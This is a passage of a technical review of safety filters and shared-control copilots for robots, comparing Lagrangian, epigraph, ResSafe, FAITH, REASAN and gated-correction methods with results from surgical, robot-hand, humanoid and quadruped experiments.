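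Dividing everything by 1 + λ, as Schaff and Walter did, keeps the updates small, but So and Fan point out that the task then almost disappears from the objective. They also found that the refined update rule by Stooke and colleagues didn't help, because that rule damps oscillations and this multiplier only climbs.

When a multiplier can only rise, its starting value also matters. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that a low starting value can permit unsafe behaviour and a high one can cause lasting overcaution.

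Zhang, Handwerker and Varga didn't test a Lagrangian method, but Zhang, So and colleagues did, using teams of simulated robots and a multiplier that started at either 1 or 5. Starting at 1 generally gave low task costs but frequent violations, while starting at 5 gave safer behaviour at a high task cost. The epigraph method kept nearly all the robots safe at a low task cost, with the same settings in every task. However, the multipliers hardly moved from their starting values because their learning rate was tiny. When the researchers raised the rate to let the multiplier adapt, training became less stable.

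In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a car that had to follow a set path among other vehicles. The epigraph policy was safe in all six scenarios, while one Lagrangian policy was safe in two and another in four. In one scenario, though, a Lagrangian policy was safe and had less than half the epigraph policy's tracking cost. Each method had only one training run and one trial per scenario.

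Another option is to fix the multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each state its own multiplier, so that danger in one state doesn't cause overcaution everywhere, and adds a squared penalty that responds immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting. In the paper's experiments, the combination made training more stable and improved both safety and reward.

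### Spheres, cubes and a hollow cone

Each cell below lists, in order, the share of time steps in the surgical simulations when the tool was within 1 centimetre of the path, within 7.5 millimetres of the obstacle, and touching the obstacle.

| Obstacle and operator | MADDPG | rMAPPO | Epigraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, fixed | 88%, 0%, 0% | 69%, 0%, 0% | 80%, 0%, 0% |
| Sphere, learned | 38%, 1%, 0% | 61%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 0%, 0% |
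| Cube, learned | 37%, 1.2%, 0% | 38%, 2.3%, 0% | 8%, 0%, 0% |
| Shifted cube, learned | 33%, 0%, 0% | 30%, 5.1%, 1.1% | 3%, 0%, 0% |
| Hollow cone, fixed | 88%, 0.6%, 0% | 80%, 4.3%, 1.8% | 36%, 0.3%, 0% |

With the sphere, the constraint was no safer than rMAPPO's penalties. When the operator was fixed, none of the three methods entered the danger region, and rMAPPO was fastest, averaging 15 seconds against 17 for the epigraph method. When the operator was learned, rMAPPO and the epigraph method both stayed clear of the sphere, but rMAPPO followed the path far more closely. None of the methods reached the goal in time with the learned operator, although rMAPPO got 97% of the way.

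The constraint made a difference when the obstacle was unfamiliar or awkward. The team took policies trained on the sphere and tested them on a cube moved 2 centimetres from its usual position. rMAPPO's tool passed through part of the cube, while the epigraph method's tool went around it.

The hollow cone showed the clearest trade-off. The root-mean-square distance from the path was 7.9 millimetres for rMAPPO and 25.8 for the epigraph method. But rMAPPO stayed close to the path partly by cutting through the cone, so some of the epigraph method's extra deviation was unavoidable. Both finished about 10 to 11 millimetres from the goal, just too far away to count as successes. MADDPG's 88% is misleading because two of its three policies stayed near the line but stopped about 25 centimetres short of the goal.

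Even so, some of the epigraph method's detour was probably unnecessary. The target clearance was only 1.25 millimetres, but h keeps improving until the clearance reaches 15.5 millimetres. Whenever h is the larger of the two terms, training favours more distance than the constraint requires, just as the budget of 0.7 favoured the inert copilot.

The team tested only one set of penalties, so these results don't give a trade-off curve for either method. A heavier penalty for touching might have kept rMAPPO out of the cone with a smaller detour than the epigraph method's.

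### Two people take over

For the final test, two people steered the simulated tool around the sphere with a Phantom Omni, a pen attached to a small desktop arm. Each made five attempts with each of six trained robot policies, for 60 attempts in all. The device couldn't measure how hard they pushed, so the program calculated their force as if a damped spring connected the pen to the tool.

| Robot policy and its training operator | Reached goal | Average time | Steps within 7.5 mm | Steps touching | Steps with opposing forces | Pen-to-tool distance |
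|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, fixed | 10 of 10 | 9 s | 3.7% | 1.9% | 59% | 30 mm |
| MADDPG, learned | 9 of 10 | 13 s | 1.1% | 0% | 90% | 80 mm |
| rMAPPO, fixed | 10 of 10 | 10 s | 4.1% | 2.1% | 69% | 17 mm |
| rMAPPO, learned | 7 of 10 | 15 s | 3.7% | 0.4% | 99.7% | 30 mm |
| Epigraph, fixed | 10 of 10 | 9 s | 0.2% | 0% | 26% | 57 mm |
| Epigraph, learned | 10 of 10 | 11 s | 1.0% | 0% | 94% | 52 mm |

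Results with simulated operators were a poor guide to results with people. In simulation with the fixed operator, no policy came within 7.5 millimetres of the sphere. With people, the two penalty policies trained with that operator touched it in about 2% of steps. Attempts that touched the sphere still counted as successes if they reached the goal. The simulation also underestimated the epigraph policy trained with a learned operator, which never finished in time in simulation but succeeded in all 10 attempts with people.

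Training with a learned partner also made the robot push against its human operators. With rMAPPO, the robot's force opposed the operator's in nearly every step, and 86% of the combined effort cancelled out. The two networks had probably adapted to each other in ways that did not suit a person. By contrast, the earlier *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2021) reported that policies trained together on part of a simulated gallbladder removal still worked when a person replaced one of them.

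The fixed operator may look more realistic than it is. It was a damped spring, and the interface also used a damped spring to convert people's hand movements into force, so the final test resembled training with the fixed operator. Its advantage over the learned operator might have been smaller if the interface had measured hand force directly.

The penalty method, rMAPPO, did better on the measure closest to obedience, the distance between the pen's position and the tool. With fixed-operator training, the root-mean-square distance was 17 millimetres for rMAPPO and 57 millimetres for the epigraph policy, which is more than the sphere's radius. Yet the epigraph policy's force opposed the operator's least often. This could happen if the pen ran ahead and the two forces pulled the tool after it. An operator might find that robot cooperative but still be unhappy with where the tip was.

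This is a very small test. The same two people had supplied the data for tuning the spring, and the team tried only one trained policy per condition, so differences between training runs could explain some of the gaps. The epigraph method had no collisions in either the simulations or the human trials, which is encouraging, but the simulations can't establish how well a surgeon could work with it. They failed to predict the penalty policies' collisions even with the sphere, the simplest obstacle, and nobody has tested any of these policies with a person on the cube or the cone.

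## A humanoid and a robot hand: a correction trained only to prevent failure

The surgical robot's reward still included progress towards a goal. ResSafe, a method for humanoid robots that Qu, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the task out of the copilot's training. It keeps a working controller fixed and trains a second network to add corrections that prevent failure. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to keep a robot hand from dropping objects and tested it for 13.3 hours on real hardware.

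An autonomous policy supplied the hand's commands, so the study can't show how well a person would work with the corrections. But the correcting network, like the lander copilot of 2020, received commands without any information about the goal behind them.

### One unit for every step survived

As Chuang and colleagues describe it, ResSafe's copilot earns this reward at each time step until the robot fails:

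reward = 1 − λ‖a_r‖²

At each step, the robot receives a reward of 1 for surviving, minus the squared size of the correction multiplied by a fixed penalty weight λ. The rewards stop once the robot leaves the states that count as safe.

Suppose a humanoid has started to tip, and ten steps of correction, each with a squared size of 2, would keep it from falling. With λ = 1, those ten steps earn a total reward of −10, whereas ten uncorrected steps would have earned 10. If the robot then walks for another 500 steps, the copilot still earns far more than if the robot had fallen. If the controller would have recovered without help, the correction lowers the copilot's reward by 20 with no benefit. Training therefore discourages needless corrections without anyone having to label commands as safe or dangerous.

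Schaff and Walter's method uses a multiplier to set the trade-off between safety and correction automatically. ResSafe sets it with a hand-chosen weight, λ, and so has all the difficulties of a fixed weight.

The original method also includes terms that reward the humanoid for keeping its base steady, penalise abrupt changes in the action, and subtract a large amount from the reward when the robot fails. The steadiness term is somewhat suspect, since a preference for slow, level flight may have been part of why the 2020 drone copilot held its pilots back. Chuang and colleagues removed all of these terms.

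### How a negative reward can teach a robot to fail

The large penalty for failing is necessary because the reward for each step, 1 − λ‖a_r‖², can be negative. Without the penalty, failing early could then give a higher total than continuing.

Failing early doesn't benefit a fully trained copilot, because it can get a reward of 1 per step by making no corrections. But training starts with random corrections. Suppose a robot has 16 joints and the correction to each is typically 0.5 in size. The squared size of the whole correction is 16 × 0.25 = 4, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is 1 − 2 = −1 per step. An episode that lasts 400 steps scores −400, and one in which the robot fails after 40 steps scores −40. Because the shorter episode scores higher, reinforcement learning may push the copilot towards failing early before it has pushed the corrections towards zero.

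In this example, surviving would score higher than failing only if the penalty for failing exceeded 360 points. Longer episodes or a larger λ would require a larger penalty.

Chuang and colleagues changed the formula instead:

reward = 1 / (1 + w‖a_r‖²/n)

Here w is the penalty weight and n is the number of joints, so ‖a_r‖²/n is the mean squared correction per joint. The reward is 1 when there is no correction and shrinks as the correction grows, but it never reaches zero. Surviving longer therefore always increases the total reward, and the designer doesn't need a penalty for failing. With w = 0.5, the random corrections in the example get a reward of 1/1.125, or about 0.89, per step, so the long episode now scores 356 and the short one 36.

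Trained corrections are much smaller. In simulation with a rubber duck, the root-mean-square correction at w = 0.5 was 15.3% of the largest possible action. The square of 0.153 is 0.0234, so a step with a correction of that size earns

1 / (1 + 0.5 × 0.0234) ≈ 0.988

Without discounting, correcting all 400 steps of a training episode by that much would reduce the total reward by less than 5 units, about what the copilot gains by holding on to the object for another quarter of a second. Constant small corrections are therefore worthwhile if they make a drop even slightly less likely.

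The formula also penalizes violent corrections only lightly. Reversing every joint from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other still receives a reward of 0.33 at w = 0.5, so even the most extreme override loses less reward than one step of survival provides. That suits a copilot meant only to prevent failure, but it gives an operator little protection from such overrides.

### A hand that has to hold on

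The robot hand had to move an object to a requested position and orientation, often holding it only with its fingertips, while the wrist pointed in any direction, including down. The four objects were a lightbulb, a rubber duck, a knife and a wineglass. An object counted as dropped if it was more than 30 centimetres from the base of the hand.

Twenty times a second, the task policy outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each of the 16 joints to set how fast that joint should turn. The correcting network, which Chuang and colleagues call a safety filter, receives these numbers, the joint positions and the object's pose, but not the goal.

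The team could have raised the penalty for drops when training the task policy. But it is hard to find the right balance between avoiding drops and reaching goals, and each attempt would have taken 28 to 42 hours of retraining per object, compared with about four hours to train a filter.

Each filter works with one object and one task policy. The team added random noise to the policy's commands during training so that the filter would encounter a wider range of them, but leaving out the noise made no significant difference in simulation.

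### The weight as a dial

The original ResSafe trains with a single λ, so a designer who wants a more cautious copilot has to train another one. Chuang and colleagues gave the network an input, w, that sets the penalty for corrections, with no penalty at w = 0. For each training episode, the program drew a value of w between 0 and 2, gave it to the network and used it to calculate the reward. The network learned to correct freely when w was small and sparingly when it was large, so the user can choose w after training.

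This also makes a trade-off curve easy to draw, since one network can run the same test at every setting. The team tried five values of w in simulation. The filter delayed the first drop with every object, and lower values generally delayed it further but reduced the number of goals reached. With the knife, lightbulb and wineglass, the filter prevented many drops and reduced success only slightly, while success fell most with the duck. For the real hand, the team chose w = 0.5, which prevented most of the drops that w = 0 prevented and reduced the number of goals reached by far less.

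Like a fixed weight, a dial applies the same trade-off between following the operator and avoiding failure to all dangers at any given moment. The weight w also isn't expressed in drops, so a user who will tolerate one drop in 300 goals has to find the right setting for each object by testing.

### 4,800 goals on the real hand

The team tested two task policies. One received the object's pose from a motion-capture system, which uses cameras around the robot to track markers on the object. The other had only a depth camera on the wrist. Each policy ran with and without a filter, and all four versions attempted the same sequence of goals. Each version attempted 50 goals for each of four objects in each of six wrist orientations, with 10 seconds allowed per goal, for a total of 4,800 goals across the four versions.

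The table shows results out of 300 goals per object, first without the filter and then with it. A goal counted as reached if the object came within 2 centimetres and 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target.

| Object | Motion capture: reached | Motion capture: drops | Depth camera: reached | Depth camera: drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 297 → 292 | 2 → 0 | 284 → 278 | 3 → 0 |
| Rubber duck | 291 → 262 | 7 → 2 | 264 → 233 | 12 → 2 |
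| Knife | 288 → 281 | 4 → 1 | 163 → 146 | 22 → 4 |
| Wineglass | 266 → 263 | 3 → 1 | 151 → 143 | 51 → 40 |
| All objects | 1,142 → 1,098 | 16 → 4 | 862 → 800 | 88 → 46 |

With motion capture, drops fell from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but success also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The counts for individual objects are too small to conclude much from.

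The filter prevented 12 drops, but the hand missed 44 more goals, 29 of them with the duck. Under a stricter tolerance of 1 centimetre and 0.2 radians, the filter reduced success by more, from 75.6% to 67.2%. With the depth camera and the looser tolerance, it reduced success from 71.8% to 66.7%, with 42 fewer drops but 62 more missed goals.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a drop matters. In this test, someone put the object back in the hand after a drop and the run continued with the next goal. If the first drop ends the job, as it might with a real wineglass, the filter is clearly worth having. With motion capture, the hand got through an average of 42.9 of its 50 goals before it first dropped the object when the filter was on, compared with 31.8 when it was off. For the depth-camera policy, the averages were 26.0 and 17.8.

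The wineglass trials with the depth-camera policy show the limits of the method, accounting for 40 of the 46 drops that remained with the filter. Chuang and colleagues compared the poses this policy estimates from its images with those from motion capture, and found occasional large errors for the knife and wineglass that did not occur in simulation. The filter for this policy uses the same camera, so it probably misjudged the glass's position too.

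### Many small corrections or a few large ones

Schaff and Walter penalised the size of a correction rather than its square, to discourage constant slight steering. The hand study tested a similar choice with the rubber duck. At w = 0.5, the hand reached 80.4% of goals in simulation when the filter trained with a squared penalty, but only 21.7% with an absolute-value penalty, averaged over three training runs each.

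The difference may come from how predictable the danger is. A drone pilot's mistake is often visible in advance, for example when the drone is heading for a wall. But Chuang and colleagues observed that an object in a seemingly stable grasp can slip after a barely visible change in the fingers' motion. If the filter can't predict which step will cause a slip, it has to make every step a little safer.

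A squared penalty favours many small corrections over one large one. Ten corrections of 0.1 have a total squared size of 0.1, while one correction of 1 has a squared size of 1. An absolute penalty treats the two cases equally, because both add up to 1. A correction of 2, which fully reverses a joint, also incurs only twice the absolute penalty of a correction of 1, compared with four times the squared penalty. An absolute penalty therefore discourages heavy intervention less than a squared one does, which would explain why the hand reached so few goals.

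Neither penalty is right for every robot. The squared penalty suits dangers that nobody can anticipate, but it produces a copilot that interferes nearly all the time.

The team also compared its filter with two that rely on a safety critic, as the surgical robot did. One executes the policy's action until the critic predicts a failure and then switches to a fallback action. The other comes from *Safety with Agency*, a project on shared autonomy in motorsport, and looks for the action closest to the policy's that satisfies a condition on the critic's prediction. These are the simulation results for the rubber duck, with three settings of the motorsport filter:

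| Filter | Goals reached | Drops per 100 goals | Time to first drop | Average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 | 154 s | None |
| Learned correction, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5 | 266 s | 15.3% |
| Closest safe action, mild | 87.4% | 6.6 | 185 s | 10.8% |
| Closest safe action, medium | 84.7% | 6.0 | 201 s | 14.4% |
| Closest safe action, strict | 82.0% | 4.8 | 230 s | 17.2% |
| Switch to fallback | 79.3% | 8.2 | 154 s | 16.5% |

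The learned correction reached a share of goals 9 percentage points higher than the strict setting of the motorsport filter did, at nearly the same drop rate. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the critic-based filters do worse because they have to predict that an action is unsafe before they intervene, and slips are hard to predict.

But the result depends on which training run the team used. The team trained three filters per object and deployed the one with the highest goal success in simulation. That filter reached 91.3% of the goals for the duck, while the average over three runs was 80.4%, slightly below the strict critic-based filter. If the deployed filter was one of those three, the other two averaged about 75%. Choosing the best of three is sensible for getting a working hand, but someone who trains a single filter should expect to lose more goals than the table shows.

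The average corrections in the table also show that the size of a correction is a poor guide to how much it interferes with the task. The hand reached fewer goals with the mild critic-based filter than with the learned one, even though the critic-based filter made smaller corrections. A task policy that observes the object twenty times a second can compensate for a small, steady correction more easily than for a sudden change of direction.

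### Where the filter got in the way

In one experiment, the hand had to spin the lightbulb about its own axis. The filter reduced the average number of turns per goal by roughly 40%, from 1.24 to 0.74 with the palm up and from 0.63 to 0.36 with the palm down. The hand never dropped the bulb, with or without the filter, so the lost rotation seems to have come from needless corrections.

The result was similar for a harder set of goals, which lay mostly outside the region where the policy had trained and were tested with the palm facing down. Depending on the object, the hand reached 28 to 42 of 50 goals without the filter and 19 to 39 with it. Only the wineglass fell, twice with the filter and twice without it.

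The filter helped when the arm swung around while the hand rotated an object, a combination that never occurred in training. The object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. Even here, in 3 of 10 trials with the bulb held high above the palm, the filter kept the bulb in the hand but stopped it from turning.

It did most harm in tasks that combined the hand with an arm:

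| Task | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a wineglass, flip it and flip it back | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Screw in a lightbulb until it lights | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pick up a rubber duck and stand it upright | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The team had set w to 1.5 for these tasks, which should have made the filter gentler than in the main test. Chuang and colleagues say the reasons are hard to determine, but they point out that neither the policy nor the filter had been trained on picking up objects or screwing. A bulb that catches in a socket stops moving freely, and an object lying on a table isn't in the hand yet. The samples are small, and only the duck's result dropped by a large amount.

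These failures resemble a possible problem with the assembly copilot, which had learned to insert pegs and might resist an operator who wanted to wait. Although the hand's filter never learned a goal, it learned what holding an object usually looks like, so it can treat an unfamiliar movement as dangerous even when the task requires it.

### A correction trained against a critic

ResSafe's copilot learns which corrections help by trying them and surviving for longer or shorter periods. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the correction more directly. Their system first learns a safety critic, Q(s, a), which predicts the worst harm that lies ahead if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as it can. A negative value means the robot can stay safe. The correcting network then minimises

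‖a_r‖² + λ·max(0, Q(s, a) + m)

where a is the corrected action and m is a safety margin. This has the same form as the speed-limit example, with the critic's prediction in place of a known limit, so the best correction to a command that the critic rates as safe is again zero. ResSafe's reward has no such cut-off, because any correction that lengthens survival can pay for itself.

The network makes almost no corrections at first, and λ rises during training to a high maximum. Safety depended heavily on this maximum in a test where a simulated object slides along a line. The object has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward encourages it to move towards a point 2 units away. With the chosen maximum, the object stayed safe every time it started from a position where safety was possible. With half that maximum it stayed safe 99.99% of the time, and with a quarter, 0.01%.

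The task policy probably made this collapse worse. Zhang and colleagues train it with the filter in place and reward it only for the task, so it can earn more reward by issuing commands that a weak filter fails to block. In a second test, with a simulated car, the same reduction to a quarter lowered safety only from 100% to 95.3%.

With the maximum doubled, the object on the line and the car both stayed safe. The object's reward was almost unchanged, and the car's fell by about 7%. In the lane-keeping test, by contrast, a very high penalty probably taught the policy itself to stay away from the edge. FAITH applies the penalty only to the correcting network, and the task policy's reward contains no safety term.

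Sometimes no action is safe, for example when someone shoves a robot towards a bystander. The second term is then positive whatever the robot does, and training pushes the network towards the action with the least predicted harm. If the network minimises its objective perfectly, the predicted harm of its chosen action is at most D²/λ above the minimum, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions. For a single motor with commands from −1 to 1, D is 2, so at λ = 100 the difference is at most 0.04.

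The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to follow velocity commands while keeping its whole body out of zones that stood for people. The simulation supplied the commands, with no human operator. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a control barrier function that adjusts the velocity command before the walking controller receives it. The function uses a simplified model in which the robot can change velocity instantly, and a gain sets how late it intervenes. Each method had 4,096 trials per task. The return is the total reward for tracking the command and walking well.

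| Method | Walking: safe trials | Walking: return | After a push: safe trials | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier function, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier function, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier function, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

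With FAITH, the walking humanoid entered a zone in about 2 of 4,096 trials and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. The barrier function with a gain of 1 had almost the same return but about 12 unsafe trials. With a gain of 0, it was as safe as FAITH but had an 11% lower return.

After a push, FAITH was less than one percentage point safer than the most cautious barrier function, a difference that could be chance. Its return was much lower because the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the zone. Zhang and colleagues define safety as protecting people, so such a fall counts as safe. A copilot rewarded for keeping the robot upright would have learned to do so even at the risk of entering the zone. Even when a correction is trained only to prevent failure, the designer must decide what counts as failure, and an operator may disagree.

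The team also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid, which recovered from a light push and fell away from some boxes after a strong one. They gave no count of successes and failures.

### With a person giving the commands

If a person controlled the robot hand, perhaps with a sensor glove, the constant small corrections would be much more noticeable. Each action sets how far a joint's target moves in the next step, so corrections accumulate. Suppose the operator holds still and the filter adds 0.15 to one joint's action at every step. The hand's controller ignores the first 0.1, to prevent drift, and turns the remaining 0.05 into 0.005 radians per step. At 20 steps a second, the joint turns by almost 6 degrees a second, or nearly 30 degrees in five seconds. The autonomous policy can compensate because it receives information about the object and the goal. A person would have to notice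 the drift and steer against it, with some delay.

Goal success would also no longer measure obedience well, because a person can change their mind. Experimenters would have to measure needless corrections directly. The lightbulb-spinning test comes closest to doing so, because its commands turned out to be safe without correction.

Training would also be harder with a person. The hand's filter trained with the same policy it later corrected, whereas designers would need a surrogate for a human operator and would risk the kind of mismatch that spoiled some of the 2020 copilots. Chuang and colleagues added noise to the commands, which made them slightly more varied. FAITH goes further by training its filter partly on randomly chosen commands. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy with it, the simulated car stayed safe every time and earned nearly the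 same reward. That is encouraging for changing operators, although the new policy had a full training run to adapt to the filter.

People would adapt too, but not necessarily in the same way. The car's average reward was 19.2 with training through the filter and 9.0 without it, and a first-time operator is closer to the untrained case. An operator who notices that the robot does less than commanded might also give more extreme commands, which can pull the corrected action further past the limit for any finite λ.

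Being able to adjust w could be more useful to a person than to an autonomous policy. Someone handling a wineglass could turn w down and accept some interference, then turn it back up for a rubber duck. But the operator would need to know when the filter can't handle a task, and results with the duck were poor at w = 1.5 in a task the filter hadn't trained on.

The designers would also have to decide where to add the correction. A person steering a humanoid with a joystick chooses a speed and a direction, and a walking controller turns these into dozens of joint movements. ResSafe-style corrections change the controller's output, so they have no simple relation to what the person asked for. *SHIELD* (2025) instead changes the command that goes into a humanoid's learned controller. It learns from data how the robot's actual motion differs from a simple model, then looks for a small change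 to the command that keeps the robot safe despite uncertainty about its motion. With this method, a real humanoid walked safely among pedestrians. If the operator asks for 1 metre per second and SHIELD passes on 0.6, the interference is 0.4 metres per second, which the operator can understand and an experimenter can measure.

The humanoid results suggest that correcting the velocity command gives up little safety. At its most cautious setting, the barrier function, which corrects that command, matched FAITH's safety while the robot walked and nearly matched it after a push. But a velocity command sets only speed and direction, so it can't specify arm movements such as pulling in an elbow. When a person controls the whole body, for example by having the robot copy their movements, the command includes the arms and legs. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) tests this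 kind of remote control in simulation and applies limits both to the motion the robot is asked to copy and to the resulting forces and movements. Users can specify those limits after training, so a new obstacle doesn't require a new copilot.

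## Deciding when to correct: conditional rewards, gates and budgets

The robot hand's filter let its user adjust the penalty weight after training, but each setting applied in every situation. Other systems vary the penalty with the situation or restrict when corrections can be applied.

### A penalty that applies only when the command is safe

*REASAN* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a network called a safety shield for a four-legged robot. The network receives a velocity command (forwards, sideways and turning) and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 180 directions. It outputs a new velocity, which a separate walking controller carries out.

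The shield's output replaces the operator's command instead of being added to it. Subtracting the command from the output gives a correction, so the two designs are easy to compare. But the shield has to learn to reproduce every safe command, whereas a residual copilot leaves a safe command unchanged by outputting zero.

The reward depends on the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the robot walks at 1 metre per second towards a person standing 3 metres away, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the person walks towards the robot at the same speed, it is 1.5 seconds. These are the main terms:

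| Event | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | Up to +4, and up to +3 for turning |
| Moving towards an obstacle | −exp(−2t), where t is the time to collision in the direction of travel |
| Touching something with any part except the feet | −100 per part |
| Moving against a safe command | −5 |
| Moving when the command is to stay put and nothing is approaching | −5 |

In the fourth row, a command counts as safe if the time to collision in the commanded direction is more than 2 seconds. The robot moves against the command if it travels more than about 104 degrees away from that direction. In the example, a robot that backs away loses 5 points per step if the person is standing still, but not if the person is walking towards it.

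The reward for matching the command barely separates a robot that stands still from one that backs away. For the linear part of the command, it is 4·exp(−4d²), where d is the difference between the commanded and actual velocities. If the command is 1 metre per second, standing still earns 0.07 points and backing away at half a metre per second earns almost zero. The extra 5 points make the difference clear. Yuan and colleagues added the term for safety, because abrupt retreats can cause collisions behind the robot, but it also protects whoever gave the command.

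The condition lets training discourage needless retreats without discouraging necessary ones. A robot that stops or steps sideways when the command is safe loses only the reward for matching the command. The condition also checks only one direction, so a forward command still counts as safe when someone is about to cross the robot's path from the side.

The commands were random in training and came from a navigation network given a goal on the finished robot, so no person issued them. In simulation, the team compared three versions of the shield without that network. Each cell lists the shares of runs that reached the goal, that ended early (presumably in a collision) and that ran out of time.

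| Shield | Widely spaced obstacles | Closely spaced obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with stationary obstacles only | 79.3%, 20.7%, 0% | 65.3%, 34.7%, 0% |
| Trained to follow a formula for avoiding obstacles | 99.0%, 0.7%, 0.3% | 31.1%, 6.6%, 62.3% |
| REASAN's shield | 90.5%, 9.5%, 0% | 81.9%, 18.1%, 0% |

The formula keeps the robot well clear of everything. That works when there is plenty of room, but the robot usually failed to reach its goal when obstacles were close together. REASAN's shield reached the goal far more often, but nearly three times as many of its runs ended early. The team didn't train a version without the penalty for moving against safe commands, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

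A real robot had no collisions in four tests totalling nearly 14 minutes. Three of them used the full system. The fourth used only the walking controller and the shield, with the command fixed at zero, while a person herded the robot back and forth by walking at it. The system failed when the sensor could not detect the danger. It missed a 30-centimetre obstacle that was too low for the sensor, and the robot fell when someone swung a small box over it from behind.

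REASAN performed less well when a rival team, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), simulated it in five environments for *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*. Among slow obstacles, it reached the goal in 86% of runs and collided in 12%. Among 20 moving obstacles, it reached the goal in 47% and collided in 51%. REASAN's shield had been trained with at most three moving obstacles, and Wu and colleagues warn that differences between environments may affect their comparisons. In one run they illustrate, REASAN reacted promptly to a single fast obstacle but failed to slow down in time when several appeared.

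### A gate driven by the operator's movements

A gate restricts the correction itself. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation*, built one for a simulated humanoid that copies a person's movements. One existing program produces commands for 29 body joints and another for 32 finger joints. Each works well enough alone, but their errors add up, so hands that should meet can end up several centimetres apart. A third network corrects both sets of commands:

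correction = m × s × tanh(u)

Here u is the network's raw output, which the tanh function maps to the range −1 to 1. The bound s is fixed for each group of joints, and is tighter for the legs than for the upper body and zero for the head. The gate m scales that bound up or down as the person moves.

A fixed formula computes the gate from half a second of the person's movement. The gate rises for the arms, waist and fingers when the hands are busy or close together, and for the legs when the person steps. It ranges from 0.5 to 1, so it never closes completely. If the bound for an arm joint were 0.2 radians, the correction could reach 0.1 with the hands idle and 0.2 with them busy.

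The reward also varies with the person's movements during training. The term for the relative position of the wrists has the most weight when the person's wrists are close together, and its weight decreases as the distance between them grows from 20 to 40 centimetres.

The team tested the system on 50 recorded movements that it had not trained on, and switched off one feature at a time. The table shows average errors:

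| Version | Position of the body | Distance between wrists | Distances between the two hands' fingertips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5 cm | 10.3 cm | 11.6 cm |
| Full system | 11.0 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.1 cm |
| Constant gate | 12.9 cm | 4.9 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Constant reward weights | 10.7 cm | 3.4 cm | 4.0 cm |
| One output layer for body and hands | 12.3 cm | 4.5 cm | 5.0 cm |
| No leg corrections | 15.3 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.0 cm |

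Most of the improvement comes from having a correction at all. The constant gate was set to the full system's average, so it allowed about as much correction overall but at the wrong times. This raised the error in the body's position by 1.9 centimetres and hardly changed the error for the hands. The varying reward weights made the average results worse and helped only when the hands were close together, where they reduced the error in wrist distance from 6.5 to 6.1 centimetres.

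Each version had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. The test also replayed recorded movements, so nobody could react to what the robot did.

The system does much more for fidelity to the operator than for hazard avoidance. Its reward penalizes the robot for hitting itself, but the network receives no information about objects or obstacles. A gate driven by the operator's movements would also suit hazard avoidance poorly. If an operator stood still while a forklift approached the robot, the gate would halve the largest possible correction just when the robot had to move.

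### A price or a budget for each intervention

In earlier work, Tan and colleagues had the copilot maximise reward while limiting how often it intervened. They compared a soft limit with a hard one. In both, the copilot's action replaces the pilot's when it intervenes.

The soft limit subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each intervention. If Q is the total future reward expected after an action, including any later penalties, the copilot should intervene when

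Q(copilot's action) − Q(pilot's action) > λ

The team illustrated this with a small grid in which reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping into water loses 10. With the penalty at 3, the copilot intervened only when the simulated person was about to enter the water. At lower penalties, it also corrected steps that were merely inefficient.

Such a penalty discourages frequent interventions but not large ones. It is the same for reversing the pilot's command as for changing it slightly, whereas Schaff and Walter's objective penalises the reversal far more. The penalty also has the familiar weakness of being the same for necessary and needless interventions.

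The hard limit is a budget, a maximum number of interventions per flight. The copilot observes how much of it remains. Once the budget is used up, the system executes whatever the pilot commands, and the copilot is penalized if it still tries to intervene. In Lunar Lander, a budget of 50 allows one second of help. If the copilot uses that second to steady the craft high above the ground, it can't prevent a crash on landing. The limit guarantees only the pilot's control, and it can make the flight less safe.

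A third version adjusts the penalty automatically, much like a Lagrange multiplier:

new λ = old λ + α(I − c′)

I is 1 if the copilot has just intervened and 0 otherwise, α is a step size, and c′ is the target rate. A target of 0.1 is supposed to mean that the pilot loses control no more than 10% of the time. But the copilots intervened often whatever the target, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this version can't serve someone who wants very little help.

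All the results come from simulated pilots. In Lunar Lander, the budget did especially badly with a pilot who often repeated the previous action, because those flights lasted longer and needed more help than the budget allowed. The fixed penalty generally gave the best scores for a given rate of intervention. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it brought an error-prone pilot close to the best possible score while intervening in 21% of steps. But someone still had to choose a penalty that suited the game's rewards.

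### Stepping in only when it helps for every goal

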